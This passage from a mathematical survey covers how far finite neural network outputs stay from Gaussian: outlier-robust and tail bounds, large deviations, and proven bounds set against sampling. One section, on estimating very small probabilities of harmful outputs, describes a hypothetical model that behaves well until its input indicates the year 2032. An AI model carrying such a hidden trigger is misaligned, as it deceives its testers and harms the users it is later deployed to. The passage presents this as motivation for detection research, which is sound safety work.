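Low kurtosis in the activation coordinates does not by itself make a network's output more Gaussian. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) removes outliers from a trained model by rotating its activation vectors and applying the opposite rotation to the weights. This leaves the model's output the same for every input, so the output's distribution is also the same. The rotation spreads each outlier over all the coordinates, which then look light-tailed but depend on each other, so the Berry–Esseen bound for independent variables does not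 apply to them. Similarly, the near-zero kurtosis in the models of Park and colleagues does not establish whether their outputs are closer to Gaussian. Answering that would require a quantity that rotations do not change, such as the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix.

### Bounds that survive outliers

We can keep a useful bound by treating the outlier coordinates exactly and applying the Gaussian approximation only to the rest. Split the inputs into the outliers $x_O$ and the remaining inputs $x_R$, and split the weights in the same way. If the remaining inputs are independent with mean zero and variance one once $x_O$ is fixed, the Berry–Esseen theorem gives

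$$\Big|P(w\cdot x\le t)-\mathbb{E}\,\Phi\Big(\frac{t-w_O\cdot x_O}{\|w_R\|}\Big)\Big|\le0.5583\,\frac{\sum_{i\in R}|w_i|^3\,\rho_i}{\|w_R\|^3},$$

where $\rho_i$ is the largest value that the third absolute moment of $x_i$ takes for any fixed $x_O$. The approximation is now a mixture of Gaussians, and the large weights no longer appear in the bound.

If one of 4,096 weights carries 10 percent of the squared norm, the others have Gaussian-like sizes, and all inputs are $\pm1$, the ordinary bound is 0.030 and cannot fall below 0.018 at any width. Conditioning on the large weight's input replaces the single Gaussian approximation with a two-component Gaussian mixture. The bound is then 0.014 and falls like $1/\sqrt n$.

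Language models seem to have few coordinates that need this treatment. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) examined the last layer of eight models with 3,584 to 5,120 coordinates and found between 4 and 36 that take extreme values on at least half of the inputs. For each neuron, the approximation requires only the distribution of the single number $w_O\cdot x_O$, which we can estimate from data. The list of coordinates may also stay valid late in training, because Dong and colleagues find that outliers move between coordinates at first and later stay in the same ones.

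If many coordinates share an outlier, we have to condition on the shared variable. In the example with the rare feature $s$, the coordinates are independent Gaussians once $s$ is fixed, so the mixture is exact. The conditional model of Wen and colleagues likewise conditions on a learned direction. In a real language model, the remaining coordinates may still depend on each other after conditioning, and no theorem appears to rule this out.

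If outliers occur only on rare inputs, it is enough to set those inputs aside. When these inputs have probability $p$ and the output on all other inputs is within $\varepsilon$ of a Gaussian, the full output is within $p+\varepsilon$ of the same Gaussian. In the example with the value of 8,000 at the first token, $p$ is $1/4{,}096\approx0.00024$, and the Gaussian should have the standard deviation of the ordinary tokens, 64, rather than that of all tokens, 140.

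## Rare outputs: additive and relative error

Setting rare inputs aside, as in the last example, changes any probability by at most 0.00024. This is an additive error, the difference between the estimated and the true probability. For an event with probability one in a billion, we need a small relative error instead, which is the additive error divided by the true probability. Kolmogorov, convex and total variation bounds are all bounds on additive error.

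For the ReLU network with one hidden layer of width 1,000, no biases and output variance 1, the total variation bound $40/n$ is 0.04. A standard Gaussian exceeds six with probability $9.9\times10^{-10}$, so the bound only places the network's probability of exceeding six between 0 and about 0.04. The Kolmogorov bound lowers the upper end to 0.02. Even the best possible constant would not help much, because the true total variation distance, about 0.00088, is still some 900,000 times the Gaussian probability. The width would have to exceed 40 billion for $40/n$ to fall below the Gaussian probability.

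### Non-uniform Berry–Esseen bounds

A natural repair is a bound that shrinks as the threshold $t$ moves outwards. For a normalised sum $S_n$ of independent, identically distributed terms with variance one and third absolute moment $\beta$, Nagaev proved

$$\big|P(S_n>t)-P(G>t)\big|\le c\,\frac{\beta}{(1+t^3)\sqrt n}.$$

Pinelis (2013), in *On the nonuniform Berry–Esseen bound*, reviewed the published values of $c$ and rejected several because their proofs contained errors. The remaining value for identically distributed terms was about 25.8. With this value and $\beta\approx3.60$ for the ReLU network, the bound at width 1,000 and $t=6$ is 0.014, about 14 million times the Gaussian probability.

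Pinelis also shows that $c$ must exceed 1.0135. Even with that value, the bound would be 0.0005. The bound falls like $t^{-3}$, too slowly to match the Gaussian tail, which falls faster than $e^{-t^2/2}$.

A bound that uses only the third moment cannot decay faster than $t^{-3}$. A single term larger than $t\sqrt n$ can push the normalized sum past $t$. A distribution with third moment $\beta$ can give each term a probability close to $\beta/(t\sqrt n)^3$ of being that large, so the probability that at least one of the $n$ terms is that large can be about $\beta/(t^3\sqrt n)$, which has the same form as the bound. The network's terms have much lighter tails, because each is a product of two Gaussians, set to zero when the neuron is inactive. A useful bound has to account for these lighter tails, usually through exponential moments.

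### Correcting the Gaussian tail

The density correction for a single output suggests how large the relative error is. Integrating it from $t$ to infinity gives

$$P(F>t)\approx P(G>t)+\frac V8\,(t^3-3t)\,\varphi(t),$$

because $(x^4-6x^2+3)\varphi(x)$ is minus the derivative of $(x^3-3x)\varphi(x)$. The table gives the second term as a percentage of the first for the ReLU network, where $V=5/n$.

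| Threshold $t$ | $P(G>t)$ | Correction at width 1,000 | Correction at width 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.023 | 0.3% | 3% |
| 3 | 0.0013 | 4% | 37% |
| 4 | $3.2\times10^{-5}$ | 14% | 137% |
| 5 | $2.9\times10^{-7}$ | 36% | 357% |
| 6 | $9.9\times10^{-10}$ | 76% | 762% |

At width 100 and $t=6$, the correction is more than seven times the term it corrects, so the expansion has broken down.

For large $t$, the ratio $\varphi(t)/P(G>t)$ is close to $t$, so the relative correction is about $Vt^4/8$. Since $V$ is of order $1/n$, the Gaussian tail is reliable only when $t$ is well below $n^{1/4}$. The correction reaches 10 percent at $t\approx3.7$ for width 1,000 and at $t\approx20$ for width one million.

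This is a leading-order calculation, not a theorem. The density expansion has an additive error of order $1/n^2$, or about $10^{-6}$ at width 1,000. That is a thousand times the probability we want to estimate at $t=6$, so the error bound cannot justify the corrected tail there.

Skewed weights shorten this range. If the output has third cumulant $\kappa_3$, the correction starts with $\tfrac{\kappa_3}6(t^2-1)\varphi(t)$, which is about $\kappa_3t^3/6$ times the Gaussian tail. Since $\kappa_3$ is of order $1/\sqrt n$, the Gaussian tail is reliable only for $t$ well below $n^{1/6}$. With the shifted exponential last-layer weights from the earlier example, the skewness term at width 1,000 and $t=4$ is 151 percent of the Gaussian tail. In the lower tail the term has the opposite sign, so the corrected probability of an output below $-4$ is negative.

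### Why finite-width tails are heavier than Gaussian

Let the weights be Gaussian, so that $F$ has the distribution of $\sqrt A\,N$. Its even moments are

$$\mathbb{E}[F^{2k}]=\mathbb{E}[N^{2k}]\;\mathbb{E}[A^k]\ge\mathbb{E}[N^{2k}]\;\mathbb{E}[A]^k,$$

by Jensen's inequality. Every even moment is at least as large as that of a Gaussian with the same variance, at any width and depth. The probability itself is $P(F>t)=\mathbb{E}[P(N>t/\sqrt A)]$. As a function of $A$, the quantity being averaged is convex while $A<t^2/3$. Far out in the tail, networks with above-average $A$ therefore add more probability than networks with below-average $A$ take away. At mean one, the convexity begins at $t=\sqrt3$, which is where $t^3-3t$ changes sign.

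Depth strengthens the effect in critical ReLU networks. In these networks, $A$ is a product of independent factors $R_\ell$ with mean one, so $\mathbb{E}[A^k]$ is the product of the $\mathbb{E}[R_\ell^k]$. Each of these is greater than 1 for $k\ge2$, so every added layer raises every even moment of the output from the fourth on. Since $V\approx5L/n$ when $L/n$ is small, the Gaussian tail is reliable only for $t$ well below $(n/L)^{1/4}$.

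With ten hidden layers of width 1,000, the total variation distance to the Gaussian is still only about 0.009. But when we average the Gaussian tail over the nearly log-normal distribution of $A$, the probability that the output exceeds six is about $7\times10^{-8}$, roughly 75 times the Gaussian value. The corrected tail is only 8.8 times the Gaussian value.

Beyond about $\sqrt n$ standard deviations, the shape of the tail changes completely. The output is then a product of $L+1$ factors, one Gaussian and $L$ of the form $\sqrt{R_\ell}$, and the most likely way for it to be huge is for all of them to be large together. Balancing their probabilities gives a tail that falls roughly like

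$$\exp\!\big(-c\,t^{2/(L+1)}\big),$$

where $c$ depends on $n$ and $L$. With one hidden layer this is an exponential tail, and deeper networks have tails heavier than any exponential.

With a bounded activation such as tanh, however, $A$ can't exceed $C_b+C_W$, so the far tail is no heavier than that of a Gaussian with this larger variance. In the non-critical networks from the depth section, $V$ settles at order $1/n$, and the leading correction stops growing with depth.

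### Cramér-type moderate deviations

A theorem about the tail should bound the ratio $P(W>t)/P(G>t)$ instead of the difference. Harald Cramér proved the first such result in 1938. Chen, Fang and Shao (2009), in *From Stein identities to moderate deviations*, state a standard form for normalised sums $W$ of $n$ independent, identically distributed terms $X_i$ with mean zero and variance one. If $\mathbb{E}[e^{c|X_1|}]$ is finite for some $c>0$, then

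$$\frac{P(W>t)}{P(G>t)}=1+O\Big(\frac{1+t^3}{\sqrt n}\Big)\qquad\text{for }0\le t\le a\,n^{1/6},$$

where $a$ depends on the distribution. Neither the range nor the order of the error can be improved in general. Chen and colleagues also weaken the moment condition to a finite $\mathbb{E}[e^{c\sqrt{|X_i|}}]$.

The theorem applies to the ReLU network with one hidden layer, whose terms have exponential tails, but $n^{1/6}$ is only 3.2 at width 1,000 and 10 at width one million, and the constant in the error term is not explicit. *Cramer's moderate deviations of modularity in network* (2024) restates Cramér's full expansion, which covers all $t$ much smaller than $\sqrt n$ and multiplies the Gaussian tail by the exponential of a power series. This network's weights are symmetric, so the cubic term vanishes and the series begins with $Vt^4/8$. This agrees with the corrected tail and confirms the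 range $n^{1/4}$ for one hidden layer.

For sums, the classical proof uses independence. Chen and colleagues replace it with Stein's method, which also works for dependent variables. They assume that

$$\mathbb{E}[Wf(W)]=\mathbb{E}\int_{-\delta}^{\delta}f'(W+s)\,d\mu(s)+\mathbb{E}[Rf(W)]$$

for a random measure $\mu$ with total mass $D$, where $\delta$ and $R$ are small and $\mathbb{E}[D\mid W]$ is bounded and close to 1. The argument has four steps.

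1. Solve Stein's equation for the event $W\ge t$. Below $t$, the solution is $f(w)=\sqrt{2\pi}\,e^{w^2/2}\,P(G\le w)\,P(G>t)$. It contains the Gaussian tail as a factor, which is how a relative error becomes possible. The price is the growing factor $e^{w^2/2}$.
2. Bound the moment generating function $h(s)=\mathbb{E}[e^{sW}]$. Its derivative is $\mathbb{E}[We^{sW}]$, and the assumed identity with $f(w)=e^{sw}$ shows that this is at most about $s\,h(s)$. Solving the inequality gives $h(s)\le e^{s^2/2}$ up to a constant factor in the permitted range.
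3. Deduce that $P(W\ge u)$ is small enough to offset $e^{u^2/2}$. The average of $W^2e^{W^2/2}$ over $0<W\le t$ is then at most of order $1+t^3$.
4. Insert this into the error from Stein's equation. The result is $P(G>t)$ times $1+t^3$ times the small quantities in the assumption.

*Cramér-type Moderate Deviation Theorems for Nonnormal Approximation* (2018) also identifies the moment generating function as the key step and extends the approach to non-Gaussian limits. This extension could matter for networks whose depth grows in proportion to their width.

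For a network with Gaussian weights and output variance 1, the identity is $\mathbb{E}[Ff(F)]=\mathbb{E}[Af'(F)]$. Then $\delta=R=0$ and $D=A$, so the relative error comes entirely from $\mathbb{E}[A\mid F]-1$. If the activation is bounded, $A$ is bounded, and the conditions appear to hold at any fixed depth with an error of order $(1+t^3)/\sqrt n$. ReLU violates the condition that $\mathbb{E}[A\mid F]$ is bounded. *Cramér-type Moderate deviations under local dependence* (2021) has a version for unbounded variables with two additional error terms, but neither paper covers neural networks.

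The same calculation gives the sharper range $n^{1/4}$ if we keep the leading term. By the earlier approximation, $\mathbb{E}[A\mid F=w]-1\approx\tfrac V2(w^2-1)$. For large $w$ below $t$, the slope of the solution is about $\sqrt{2\pi}\,w\,e^{w^2/2}P(G>t)$. The Gaussian density cancels the exponential, and

$$P(F>t)-P(G>t)=\mathbb{E}\big[(A-1)f'(F)\big]\approx P(G>t)\int_0^t\frac V2\,w^3\,dw=\frac{Vt^4}8\,P(G>t).$$

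A rigorous version for deep networks would need explicit bounds on the higher cumulants of the output. Macci, Pacchiarotti and Torrisi (2026) consider this approach in *Large and moderate deviations for Gaussian neural networks* but leave it for future work, because Hanin's cumulant estimates do not specify their constants.

### Saddlepoint approximation

The central limit theorem is most accurate near the mean, so one way to handle a rare event is to change the distribution so that the event becomes typical. Exponential tilting does this by giving each outcome $F$ a weight proportional to $e^{\theta F}$. We choose $\theta$ so that the reweighted distribution has mean $t$, apply a Gaussian approximation to it, and then undo the weights exactly. Pinelis describes the same tilt as one of the three main components of Nagaev's proof.

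The method needs the logarithm of the moment generating function, $K(\theta)=\log\mathbb{E}[e^{\theta F}]$. For the ReLU network with one hidden layer it has a closed form,

$$K(\theta)=n\log\Big[\tfrac12+\tfrac12\Big(1-\frac{2\theta^2}n\Big)^{-1/2}\Big],\qquad \theta^2<\frac n2,$$

which follows from a formula that Macci and colleagues derive for the conditional variance. Let $\theta$ solve $K'(\theta)=t$, and set $r=\sqrt{2(\theta t-K(\theta))}$ and $u=\theta\sqrt{K''(\theta)}$. The saddlepoint formula of Lugannani and Rice is

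$$P(F>t)\approx P(G>r)+\varphi(r)\Big(\frac1u-\frac1r\Big).$$

| Width | $t$ | Gaussian tail | Corrected tail | Saddlepoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4 | $3.17\times10^{-5}$ | $3.60\times10^{-5}$ | $3.61\times10^{-5}$ |
| 1,000 | 6 | $9.9\times10^{-10}$ | $1.74\times10^{-9}$ | $1.95\times10^{-9}$ |
| 100 | 4 | $3.17\times10^{-5}$ | $7.5\times10^{-5}$ | $8.3\times10^{-5}$ |
| 100 | 6 | $9.9\times10^{-10}$ | $8.5\times10^{-9}$ | $5.0\times10^{-8}$ |

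At width 1,000 and $t=6$, the network's probability is about twice the Gaussian value, and the corrected tail accounts for most of the difference. At width 100, the probability is about 50 times the Gaussian value, and the corrected tail is too small by a factor of nearly six. The next term of the saddlepoint expansion changes the last entry by about 0.1 percent.

The formula is an approximation without a proven numerical error bound, but the tilt also gives a bound that holds at every width. By Markov's inequality applied to $e^{\theta F}$,

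$$P(F>t)\le e^{-(\theta t-K(\theta))}.$$

At width 1,000 and $t=6$, this Chernoff bound is $3.1\times10^{-8}$. It is 16 times too large, but more than a million times smaller than the 0.04 bound from total variation.

With two or more ReLU layers, $\mathbb{E}[e^{\theta F}]$ is infinite for every $\theta\ne0$, because a product of two or more of the $R_\ell$ has too heavy a tail. We can still bound the tail of $F$ using moments. Since $F$ is symmetric, $P(F>t)\le\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}|F|^p/t^p$ for every $p>0$, and in a critical ReLU network we can calculate the moment as a product over layers. For ten layers of width 1,000 and $t=6$, the bound is smallest at $p\approx22$, where it is about $8\times10^{-7}$. The total variation bound for the same network is 0.41.

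### Large deviation theorems

Moderate deviation theorems of Cramér's type stop well short of $t=\sqrt n$. A large deviation principle describes outputs of that size. Informally, it gives a rate function $I$ such that the probability that $F/\sqrt n$ lies in a set $B$ behaves like

$$\exp\!\Big(-n\,\inf_{z\in B}I(z)\Big).$$

Macci and colleagues prove such a principle for Gaussian networks of any fixed depth. Their main theorem covers bounded, continuous activations and any finite list of inputs, and a separate argument covers ReLU at one input. In general, $n$ is the width of the layer that grows most slowly. For one output at one input the rate function is

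$$I(z)=\inf_{a}\Big\{I_A(a)+\frac{z^2}{2a}\Big\},$$

where $I_A(a)$ is the rate at which a conditional variance near $a$ becomes unlikely. A large output can come from unusual last-layer weights, from an unusually large conditional variance, or from both, and the infimum selects the most likely combination. Since $I_A$ is zero at the limiting variance $K$, the rate is at most the Gaussian one, $z^2/(2K)$. An extra layer of the same width in a critical ReLU network can only lower it, because that layer can take its typical value at no cost.

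For critical ReLU networks with equal widths and $z=1$ (an output of $\sqrt n$ standard deviations), the minimisation gives these rates.

| Hidden layers | $I(1)$ |
|---|---|
| Gaussian limit | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.11 |

At width 1,000 and one hidden layer, the probability of such an output is roughly $e^{-314}$, compared with $e^{-500}$ for a Gaussian.

A rate function gives only the exponent of a probability. It does not determine factors whose logarithm grows more slowly than $n$, such as $e^{\sqrt n}$, which is about $5\times10^{13}$ at width 1,000. The theorem therefore gives neither an upper nor a lower bound at a particular width. The Chernoff bound for one hidden layer is a separate result that has the same exponent and holds at every width.

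Macci and colleagues also prove a moderate deviation principle, which is weaker than a Cramér-type moderate deviation result despite the similar name. For thresholds $t$ that grow more slowly than $\sqrt n$, $\log P(F>t)$ is asymptotically $-t^2/(2K)$, as for the Gaussian limit. This can hold even when the Gaussian tail probability is wrong by a large factor. For the ReLU network with one hidden layer, width one million and $t=n^{0.3}\approx63$, the correct probability is about 17,000 times the Gaussian one, but this changes the exponent, about $-1{,}990$, by only half a percent. As the width grows, the factor goes to infinity even though the relative change in the exponent goes to zero.

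Later work extends the large deviation principle to more networks and to whole functions. *Large deviations of Gaussian neural networks with ReLU activation* (Vogel, 2024) treats networks whose activations grow at most linearly, evaluated at any finite list of inputs, and simplifies the rate function. If the activation grows faster than linearly, the exponential moments of the conditional variance are infinite and the probabilities no longer decay exponentially in $n$.

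Macci, Pacchiarotti and colleagues (2026), in *Functional large deviations for wide deep neural networks with Gaussian initialization*, prove the large deviation principle for the whole random function on any compact set of inputs, with any Lipschitz activation. It covers events such as the largest output over that set exceeding $z\sqrt n$. They also repair Vogel's proof, one step of which fails in general. Andreis, Bassetti and Hirsch (2026) prove a functional principle for the random covariance, including after Bayesian updating with a Gaussian likelihood. Bassetti, De Palma and Ladelli (2026), in *Large deviation principles for convolutional Bayesian neural networks*, prove the first large deviation principle for convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position of an image. The number of channels takes the place of the width.

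*Large deviations of one-hidden-layer neural networks* (Hirsch and Willhalm, 2024) studies training by stochastic gradient descent in the mean-field scaling, where the number of neurons and the number of steps grow together. It gives the exponential rate at which the probability of the whole path of the weights departing from its deterministic limit decays. Such departures come from unusual initial weights or training data. The result requires a bounded activation and initial weights from a bounded set, which excludes Gaussian initialisation. The rate is the solution of an optimisation problem and has no closed form. Hirsch and Willhalm consider an extension to several hidden layers to be very far off.

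### Estimating very small probabilities of harmful outputs

The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research organisation, studies rare outputs because some of them could be catastrophic. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) considers a model, a distribution of inputs and a precise definition of a catastrophic output, where the catastrophe is too rare to appear in any feasible number of samples. Its probability still matters because it can rise sharply when the inputs change after deployment.

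Hilton's example is a model that behaves well until its input convincingly shows that the year is 2032. Testers may be unable to write such an input, but they could randomise the details they are unsure of, so that some inputs in the distribution would trigger the bad behaviour. A method that estimates the tiny probability of a trigger could then reveal the danger without finding one, and developers could select against models with a high estimate.

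This problem concerns the random-input law of a trained network, whereas the large deviation theorems for Gaussian networks concern the random-weight law, which can have different tails. For one neuron with 4,096 independent $\pm1$ inputs and fixed, Gaussian-like weights, the fourth cumulant is negative, and the leading correction lowers the tail probability at six standard deviations to about 7 percent below the Gaussian value. A relative-error theorem by Chen and colleagues for independent terms of different sizes covers this neuron. But its error term contains an exponential factor that exceeds $e^{20}$ here, so the theorem gives no useful numerical bound.

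Trained language models depart further from the Gaussian. Hilton and Gabriel Wu tested methods for estimating how often a small transformer, with one to four layers, gives a chosen token the highest logit, the score from which the model computes a token's probability. They picked tokens for which this happens with probability between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and measured the true values with a billion samples. Each method could use about as much computation as 100,000 runs of the model.

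The first method modelled the logits as Gaussian, but the Gaussian that fitted the bulk of the distribution did not capture the tails. The second method assumes that uncorrelated parts of a vector are independent, as they are in a Gaussian vector. It splits each sampled vector from the last hidden layer into a one-dimensional part and a remainder, then combines every one-dimensional part with every remainder. This turns $N$ samples into $N^2$ artificial ones without assuming a Gaussian shape. It did better than both the Gaussian fit and plain sampling. The best results came from importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution that makes the event more common and reweights them to correct for the change.

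Hilton scored the methods with the Itakura–Saito loss, which depends only on the ratio of the estimated probability to the true probability. An additive score would have been almost useless here, because estimating zero for every token gives an additive error below 0.00001 but a relative error of 100 percent.

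## Proven bounds compared with sampling

Sampling can estimate the output distribution of random networks without a limit theorem. One draws many networks, runs the same input through each, and counts how often the output falls in a given range. This estimate also has an error, but standard inequalities bound it in advance, and the bound shrinks with every further draw. A proven Gaussian bound is useful in practice if it gives the same accuracy for less work.

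A fair comparison between a proven bound and sampling uses the same probability law, quantity and accuracy for both. If the question concerns one trained network over many inputs, the samples must be inputs, and a bound on the law over random weights does not apply. A bound on the Kolmogorov distance should be compared with a sampled distribution function rather than a sampled mean. Sampling takes computing time, while evaluating a theorem's bound takes almost none. But a theorem covers only networks that meet its assumptions, and the accuracy it gives at a given width is fixed.

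### Error intervals from samples

Suppose that an event has probability $p$ and occurs in a fraction $\hat p$ of $N$ independent samples. Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, states that

$$P\big(|\hat p-p|\ge\varepsilon\big)\le 2\exp(-2N\varepsilon^2).$$

Setting the right side to 0.05 gives $N=\ln(40)/(2\varepsilon^2)\approx1.84/\varepsilon^2$. An error of at most 0.01 with 95 percent confidence therefore requires about 18,400 samples. The formula doesn't depend on the network's width or depth, and it holds for samples from any distribution.

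The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality extends this to the whole distribution function. With the constant that Pascal Massart proved in 1990, the probability that the sampled distribution function differs from the true one by more than $\varepsilon$ at one or more thresholds is also at most $2\exp(-2N\varepsilon^2)$. So the same 18,400 samples are enough to give the same guarantee at all thresholds at once.

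The rule of three gives a sharper bound for rare events. If an event of probability $p$ never occurs in $N$ samples, then $p$ is at most $3/N$ with 95 percent confidence. This is because the probability of seeing no occurrences is $(1-p)^N$, which falls below 0.05 once $p$ exceeds about $3/N$. Showing at this confidence that an event has probability below one in a billion takes three billion samples without an occurrence.

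At 95 percent confidence, up to one data set in twenty gives an interval that misses the true value. Reducing the chance of failure to one in a billion raises the factor from 1.84 to 10.7, which takes only 5.8 times as many samples. A theorem has no such chance of failure if its proof is correct, but some proofs are wrong, such as those behind the Berry–Esseen constants that Pinelis rejected.

Sampling cannot replace a proven bound on total variation distance. For example, the uniform distribution on a trillion fixed draws from a Gaussian has total variation distance 1 from that Gaussian, yet a million samples from it would look just like Gaussian samples. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error in the estimated probability of an event chosen in advance. It can also handle a list of such events, but at 95% confidence a million events require 4.7 times as many samples as one. A total variation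 bound applies to all events, including those a user picks after seeing the data.

### How many samples a proven bound is worth

For the critical ReLU network with Gaussian weights and no biases, the proof by Favaro and colleagues gives bounds of $8V$ for any event and $4V$ for the distribution function, where $V=(1+5/n)^L-1$. Dividing 1.84 by the square of each bound gives the number of samples that achieves the same accuracy at 95 percent confidence.

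| Hidden layers | Width | Any one event, $8V$ | Equivalent samples | Distribution function, $4V$ | Equivalent samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 0.039 | 1,200 | 0.020 | 4,800 |
| 1 | 4,096 | 0.0098 | 19,000 | 0.0049 | 77,000 |
| 8 | 4,096 | 0.078 | 300 | 0.039 | 1,200 |
| 32 | 4,096 | 0.32 | 18 | 0.16 | 73 |

When $V$ is small, the bounds are proportional to $L/n$, so the equivalent number of samples grows like $(n/L)^2$. For a single event, the bound matches a million samples at a width of about 29,500 with one hidden layer and about 295,000 with ten.

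The loose constant accounts for most of this. The bound $8V$ is about 46 times the true distance, which reduces the equivalent number of samples by the square of that factor, roughly 2,100. At width 4,096 with one hidden layer, the Gaussian approximation is as accurate as 40 million samples, but the proof guarantees only the accuracy of 19,000. With 32 hidden layers, the figures are 38,000 and 18. The approximation is the better choice in all four rows for a user who trusts it, but sampling is often better for one who needs a guarantee.

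The samples also take little computation. The output at one input depends on the earlier layers only through the conditional variance $A=R_1\cdots R_L$, so there is no need to draw every weight, which would take about 3.2 million random numbers per sample for a network with 784 inputs and one hidden layer of width 4,096. For ReLU, each factor $R_\ell$ is $2/n$ times the sum of $B$ squared standard Gaussians, where $B$ is the number of active neurons and has a binomial distribution. A standard library can draw the binomial number and the sum of squares directly, so one output takes two random numbers per hidden layer and a final Gaussian. The 19,000 samples in the table take fewer than 60,000 random numbers.

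We can sample even more efficiently by drawing only $A$, not the final Gaussian, and averaging $\Phi(t/\sqrt A)$, where $\Phi$ is the Gaussian distribution function. This works because $P(F\le t)=\mathbb{E}[\Phi(t/\sqrt A)]$. At width 4,096 with one hidden layer and $t=1$, $\Phi(t/\sqrt A)$ has a standard deviation of 0.0042, compared with 0.37 for the plain yes-or-no count, so this method needs about 7,500 times fewer draws to reach the same standard error. A hundred draws give a standard error of 0.0004, about a twelfth of the proven bound of 0.0049 on the distribution function, although a standard error is weaker than a guaranteed interval.

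The comparison favours sampling more when there are several inputs. Each sampled network gives outputs at all the inputs, so the sample size required by Hoeffding's inequality for a joint event does not depend on the number of inputs. For two perpendicular inputs and one hidden layer, Celli and Peccati's entropy bound is about 0.31 at width 4,096, and 20 samples are enough to match it.

In the far tail, the number of samples needed to match a proven bound depends on the theorem used. For the network with one hidden layer of width 1,000, the Kolmogorov bound limits the probability of an output above six standard deviations to about 0.02. By the rule of three, 150 samples without such an output give the same limit. The Chernoff bound for this event is $3.1\times10^{-8}$, which takes about 97 million samples to match. For ten layers of this width, the moment bound is $8\times10^{-7}$, which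 takes about 3.7 million samples to match.

A proven bound can also take less computation than sampling for a single neuron with fixed weights. For 4,096 independent $\pm1$ inputs and weights whose magnitudes are distributed like those of Gaussian draws, the Berry–Esseen bound is 0.0139. Sampling would need about 9,500 input vectors to match that accuracy, while computing the bound takes one pass over the weights, roughly the work of a few samples. The bound also applies to trained weights, provided the inputs are independent.

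### The numerical size of explicit constants

For general weights, Celli gives a bound on the Kolmogorov and Wasserstein distances with every constant written out. The bound is a product of many factors, some of which depend on the network. Setting $L=1$ and giving each factor its smallest possible value shows how small the bound could ever be, though no single useful network attains all of these values.

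| Factor | Smallest value |
|---|---|
| Leading number, $7\cdot2^{20}$ | $7.3\times10^{6}$ |
| Factor from a moment inequality, more than $(4\sqrt{10})^{12}$ | $1.7\times10^{13}$ |
| Factor with the slope of the activation, at least $8^{3.5}$ | $1.4\times10^{3}$ |
| Number $5^2\cdot2^{26}$ inside the quantity $M$ | $1.7\times10^{9}$ |
| Dependence of $M$ on the bias variance, smallest near $C_b=1.52$ | $9.2\times10^{7}$ |
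| Dependence of $M$ on the 20th moment of the weights | $8$ |

The first three factors multiply to $1.8\times10^{23}$. The quantity $M$, which a separate lemma in the paper defines, contributes a further factor of at least $1.2\times10^{18}$. The bound therefore always exceeds $2\times10^{41}/\sqrt n$ and can fall below 1 only when the width exceeds about $5\times10^{82}$. Ordinary parameter values make the constant even larger, more than $10^{79}$ in the example from the section on depth. No network can be built that wide, so the theorem's numerical guarantee cannot replace any sampling.

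Most of the constant comes from simplifications late in the proof. Before these simplifications, Celli has an inequality for the last layer that contains the moments of the weights and activations and the mean squared error of the conditional variance. With one hidden layer, we can calculate all of these exactly. For the ReLU network without biases, the terms add up to $31/\sqrt n$, of which $21/\sqrt n$ comes from a single term with sixth moments. The table compares this bound with others on the Kolmogorov distance for the same network at width 4,096.

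| Bound for one hidden layer | Formula | At width 4,096 | Equivalent samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celli, ReLU at general depth | $79/\sqrt n$ | 1.2 | none |
| Celli, before simplification | $31/\sqrt n$ | 0.48 | 8 |
| Berry–Esseen | $1.69/\sqrt n$ | 0.026 | 2,600 |
| Two uses of Stein's equation | $20/n$ | 0.0049 | 77,000 |
| Leading term of the true distance | $0.34/n$ | 0.000084 | 260 million |

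The Berry–Esseen theorem also gives usable bounds when the last layer's weights are not Gaussian. With Gaussian weights in the first layer, the bound at width $n$ is $1.06/\sqrt n$ for last-layer weights of $\pm1$ and $2.56/\sqrt n$ for shifted exponential weights. At width 4,096, these bounds are about as tight as those from 6,700 and 1,200 samples, respectively.

This approach applies only to networks with one hidden layer. Celli's separate bound for bounded activations also covers deeper networks, and its constants are far smaller than those of the general theorem. For a tanh network with one hidden layer, Gaussian weights and $C_W=C_b=1$, the bound is about $1{,}400/\sqrt n$, which falls below 1 at a width of about two million. Layers in present networks are narrower than that, but the constant of 1,400 is about 76 orders of magnitude smaller than the constant of $10^{79}$.

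### Mixtures with a computable error

A single Gaussian has a fixed error at a given width. To avoid this limit, one can approximate the output by a mixture of several Gaussians and compute a bound for the mixture. *Finite Neural Networks as Mixtures of Gaussian Processes* (Adams, Lahijanian and Laurenti, 2024) presents an algorithm that, for any network with random parameters and any $\varepsilon>0$, returns a mixture of Gaussian processes provably within $\varepsilon$ of the network at a finite set of inputs. The user chooses the accuracy, as with sampling, but the guarantee holds with certainty.

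The ReLU network shows why this is possible at a fixed width. Its output is $\sqrt A\,N$, so replacing $A$ with one of $k$ fixed values turns the output into a mixture of $k$ Gaussians. Coupling the original output and the mixture through the same $N$ bounds their $W_2$ distance by the root mean square error in $\sqrt A$. With 32 hidden layers of width 4,096, $\sqrt A$ has a standard deviation of about 0.10, which is the bound for a single Gaussian. Sixteen well-chosen values reduce the bound to about 0.010, and with more values it falls roughly like $1/k$.

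This coupling gives as loose a bound here as it did for several inputs. The true $W_2$ distance to a single Gaussian in this example is about 0.012, so the first sixteen components do little more than offset the looseness of the proof. With 160 components the bound is about 0.001, which is smaller than the distance to any single Gaussian at this width.

Because their error bound is differentiable, Adams and colleagues can also use gradient descent on it to tune a network's parameter distribution until the network behaves like a chosen Gaussian process. A Bayesian user can then state prior beliefs as a Gaussian process, which is easier to interpret than a distribution over weights.

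When the weights are fixed and the input is random, the corresponding problem is to approximate the distribution of the output. Kuang and Lin (2026), in *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks*, approximate the distribution at each layer by a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance, but they still need samples to assess the result. They draw one network from each of 36 ensembles with more than one hidden layer, use three input distributions, and measure the Wasserstein distance between the Gaussian and the true output distribution with quasi-Monte Carlo simulation, which replaces random inputs with evenly spread ones. They also find that the mean-field approximation, which ignores correlations between neurons, often gives a distribution that is too narrow, for instance in a wide trained network with a sine activation. These measurements do not guarantee the same results for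 other networks.

### Estimating a mean output without samples

Wu and colleagues aim to outperform sampling with an algorithm that takes the weights of one network and estimates its mean output over standard Gaussian inputs. The networks have layers of equal width and random Gaussian weights with variance $2/n$, and in the main setting they have no biases.

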